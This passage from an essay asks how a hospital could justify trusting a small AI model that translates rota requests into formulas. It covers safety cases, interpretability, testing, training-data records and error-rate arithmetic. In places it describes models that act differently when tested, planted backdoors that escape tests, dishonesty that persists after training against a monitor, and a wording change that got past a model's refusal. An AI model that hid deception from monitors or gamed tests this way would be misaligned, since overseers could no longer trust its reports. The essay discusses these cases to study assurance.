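*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of argument that an advanced AI system is safe. A developer can argue that the system cannot cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the system would behave well even though it could do harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first two would be the most useful for the ward, because they don't require anyone to establish what the translator is trying to do.

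A safety case's list may be incomplete, since nobody will test for something they haven't thought of, such as the Friday night shift. Researchers can also end up pursuing a measure of success instead of the thing it was supposed to measure. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a test set and still miss real deception. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that this pressure shapes the whole research programme, because researchers keep the methods that beat a score, whether or not those methods produced any understanding.

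A commenter on Gao's essay added that using a method can weaken it. If developers keep training the translator until the monitor stops finding dishonest summaries, the translator may become honest, or it may still be dishonest in ways the monitor can't detect. The hospital can reduce this risk by keeping one monitor out of training and using it only for the final inspection.

How much partial understanding helps depends on where the gaps are. In the introduction to a 2025 interview with Nanda, Wiblin describes the hope that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time will help people "muddle through", if other techniques fill in the gaps. That might be enough to notice that the idea of deceiving someone often comes up in a model's computation. But one misread word can ruin a translation. If a formula depends on 20 concepts and researchers have a 90% chance of identifying each, their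 chance of identifying all 20 is 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%, assuming the misses are independent.

Gao worries that the pragmatic approach's methods will fail on future models very different from today's. This is less of a problem for the ward's translator. It can stay the same for years, so a method has to work only on that model. However, the hospital would have to repeat the work each time it installed a new version.

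### Is a good record enough without an explanation?

Some philosophers argue that people can be justified in relying on a system without knowing how it works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, defend this view for computer simulations, which often involve too many steps for anyone to follow. Their position, which they call computational reliabilism, is that scientists can be justified in believing the results if the process is reliable, meaning that it gives correct results most of the time. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the software and comparing its results with the world, from seeing whether the results hold when the assumptions change, from the history of similar methods, and from expert judgment.

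The hospital could collect all of these. Specialists could compare formulas with requests, testers could reword the requests, and the ward could record which rotas caused problems. The history would be the weakest of the three, because each new version of the translator would have a short one.

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors already rely on treatments they don't fully understand. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders although its mechanism is still uncertain. London adds that medical explanations are often incomplete or wrong, so careful trials deserve more trust than a plausible story about causes. Insisting on models that people can explain could harm patients if less explainable models are more accurate.

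For ordinary mistakes, London's argument applies well to the translator. If the model drops the staffing condition once in 5,000 requests, a large trial on realistic requests will probably reveal it, and the manager will gain little from a theory of why it happens. Several plausible explanations of neural networks have also turned out to be wrong, which supports London's caution.

But aspirin cannot react to being in a trial, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 could react to being tested, and its perfect score reflected this. A small translator may well be unable to recognise a test, but the hospital cannot tell from test scores alone, because a model that recognises tests would also score well. A model with a planted backdoor would score well too. A good record also supports predictions only about similar conditions, and it may not be obvious which changes matter. Aspirin works the same however a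 doctor words the prescription, but small changes in wording can alter a translator's output.

*Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (Creel, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of transparency: knowing which algorithm a system follows, knowing how the code carries out that algorithm, and knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data. People can have one of these without the others, and which one they need depends on the task. When full transparency is impossible, they can still seek the kind that is most useful.

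Knowing the translator's algorithm would mean knowing how it generally decides the order of quantifiers. Knowing how the network carries out that algorithm would help an engineer repair a fault. If the manager complains about one rota, the hospital mainly needs to know what happened in that run, including the exact request, model version and settings. It can already save all of these, then repeat the run and see which word changed the formula. The hospital could find out this way that the translator took "weekend" to start on Saturday, without knowing anything about the model's neurons.

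### Why people trust human interpreters

A patient who speaks no English relies on an interpreter without knowing anything about the interpreter's neurons. If that is reasonable, it can seem unfair to demand a mechanistic explanation of a small language model.

One answer is that people can predict many of each other's errors from their own experience. The patient knows that a tired interpreter may skip details and that a relative may soften bad news, because the patient would be tempted to do the same. Language models, however, can fail in ways that have no human counterpart. An interpreter who refused to help with a harmful request would be unlikely to agree just because someone replaced "best way" with "leading method", but a change of that kind had a very large effect on Llama-3.1-8B.

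Interpreters also train, pass examinations and can lose their jobs for misleading a patient. They can stop to ask what someone meant, and they usually know when a conversation is beyond their ability. A translator model can ask questions too, but the hospital has to find out whether it asks them at the right moments. Punishing the model for a bad summary would achieve little unless it led to better training.

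A model's mistakes also spread further. An interpreter who misunderstands "weekend" affects only the people in the room, but if a thousand hospitals use the same model, the same mistake can affect every ward with a Friday night shift on the same day. A second interpreter will often notice the first one's error because interpreters vary, but a second copy of the model will usually repeat it.

Trust in interpreters rests on a great deal of knowledge, which the hospital would have to replace with something else if it used a model. None of this shows that the replacement must be a mechanistic explanation. In some ways, a model is easier to study than an interpreter. Nobody can make an interpreter translate the same sentence 100,000 times, read everything the interpreter has ever read, or record the activity of every neuron in the interpreter's brain. For an everyday rota, thorough testing and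 a visible grid might give the manager at least as much reason to trust the model as a patient has to trust a competent interpreter.

The comparison with human interpreters is weakest when the other party may be hostile. In diplomatic negotiations, each side often brings its own interpreter, because even a competent interpreter might favour the other side. The two-part design exists because the solver might try to manipulate people. A human interpreter in the translator's place would also need protection against a much more capable speaker, and years of accurate work in hospitals would be weak evidence of how well that person would resist manipulation.

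### Can one kind of evidence replace another?

The European aviation safety agency, EASA, advised in 2026 that assurance, data management and explainability are more useful together than as separate checklists, and that a machine-learning model's behaviour is inseparable from its data and training. This advice also fits the translator, because mechanistic explanations, tests and knowledge of the training data each leave different gaps.

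Testing is the main way to assess random slips. Suppose every training example has its quantifiers in the right order, and researchers know that the translator compares the evidence for the two orders and writes the one with more support. They still don't know how often the evidence for the two orders is nearly equal in real requests. The hospital can find out by running the translator on a large sample of those requests.

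Some gaps in a translator's knowledge are easier to confirm from its training data than from tests or its activations. The translator may have stored Ana's phone number but not produce it in a million tests because nobody found the right prompt. Researchers who search its activations may not recognise the number if it is spread over many neurons. Only a reliable record of the training data can show that the model was never trained on it.

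If someone adds a backdoor by editing the finished weights, it leaves no trace in the training data, and ordinary tests will probably miss its trigger. The evidence would be in the weights, and an explanation that accounted for everything affecting the order of the quantifiers could reveal it. Current methods cannot guarantee this, and theoretical work on undetectable backdoors suggests that even inspecting every weight may sometimes fail.

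For a narrow claim, one kind of evidence can replace another. If we test all 400,000 sentences of a template, we don't need an explanation for those sentences, and if we had a proof about the mechanism, we wouldn't need to test them. For broader claims, different kinds of evidence mostly supplement each other, and they add less when they miss the same faults.

Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplier's model has a certain fault. A round of tests would detect the fault 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tests find nothing, the chance that the fault is present falls to:

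(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2.2%

Inspecting the training data would lower the chance from 2.2% to about 0.4% if the inspection were as good as the tests and missed faults independently of them. The chance would stay at 2.2% if the inspection missed exactly the same faults as the tests. A second round of similar tests is closer to this second case, so the hospital would usually learn more from a different kind of evidence.

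Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong result for one of their test programs, although Knight and Leveson had found many shared failures among separately written programs. Yang and colleagues suggest that compilers fail differently because most bugs arise in the middle stages, where each compiler represents programs in its own way. Two language models may be more likely than two compilers to make the same mistakes, since language models usually share a basic design and learn from much of the same text.

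Understanding also does not guarantee good behaviour. Nanda and colleagues expected detectors built from a sparse autoencoder's readable features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary detectors, but they mostly did not. So an explanation of how the translator orders quantifiers would give the hospital a reason to predict that it will work on a new ward, but the hospital should still test that prediction there.

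### How the setting changes the requirement

The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm an error does, how many requests people make and how many errors the other checks miss:

acceptable error rate = harmful errors tolerated per year / (requests per year × share of errors that the checks miss)

Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 requests a year through the translator. It would tolerate one bad rota a year, but only one wrong dosing plan for a dangerous drug in 1,000 years. An outside check catches either nine in ten errors or none.

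| Use | Harmful errors tolerated | Share of errors missed | Acceptable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rota with a check | 1 a year | 10% | 1 in 100 |
| Rota without a check | 1 a year | 100% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Drug doses with a check | 1 in 1,000 years | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Drug doses without a check | 1 in 1,000 years | 100% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

About 300 flawless tests would be enough for the rota, which has a check, but the drug doses, which have none, would need about 3 million, each with an answer someone had confirmed. The hospital could not realistically collect that many, so it would need another kind of evidence, a better check, or a different way of planning doses. Amodei observes that people keep AI out of many high-stakes uses because nobody can put firm limits on the errors it might make.

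The 10% is an average over all errors, and it can hide the worst ones. If a second translator shares the first one's misreading of "weekend", the ward has no check on that error. The hospital should therefore focus on understanding the faults that its checks share with the translator. Pothon's *Dissimilar tools* examines a similar question in aviation: how far using two different tools can change the level of qualification each one needs.

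How well we need to understand the translator also depends on whether someone can check its formal statement. The rota's formula is two lines long, so a colleague who knows the ward and the notation can compare it with the request in a minute, and how the translator produced it matters very little. If the formula covered staffing for a whole region and ran to 40 pages, the colleague might approve it after reading only the first few. We would then need much stronger evidence that the translator is reliable, even if its error rate were the same.

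A solver that reads well protects only the translation of requests sent to it. If a very capable solver returns a long plan for the region's hospitals, the manager may know only from the translator's summary which of the many valid plans the solver chose. To justify relying on that summary, she would need evidence that the translator rarely writes false sentences, and also evidence about how it decides what to leave out and whether the solver's choice of plan can influence that decision.
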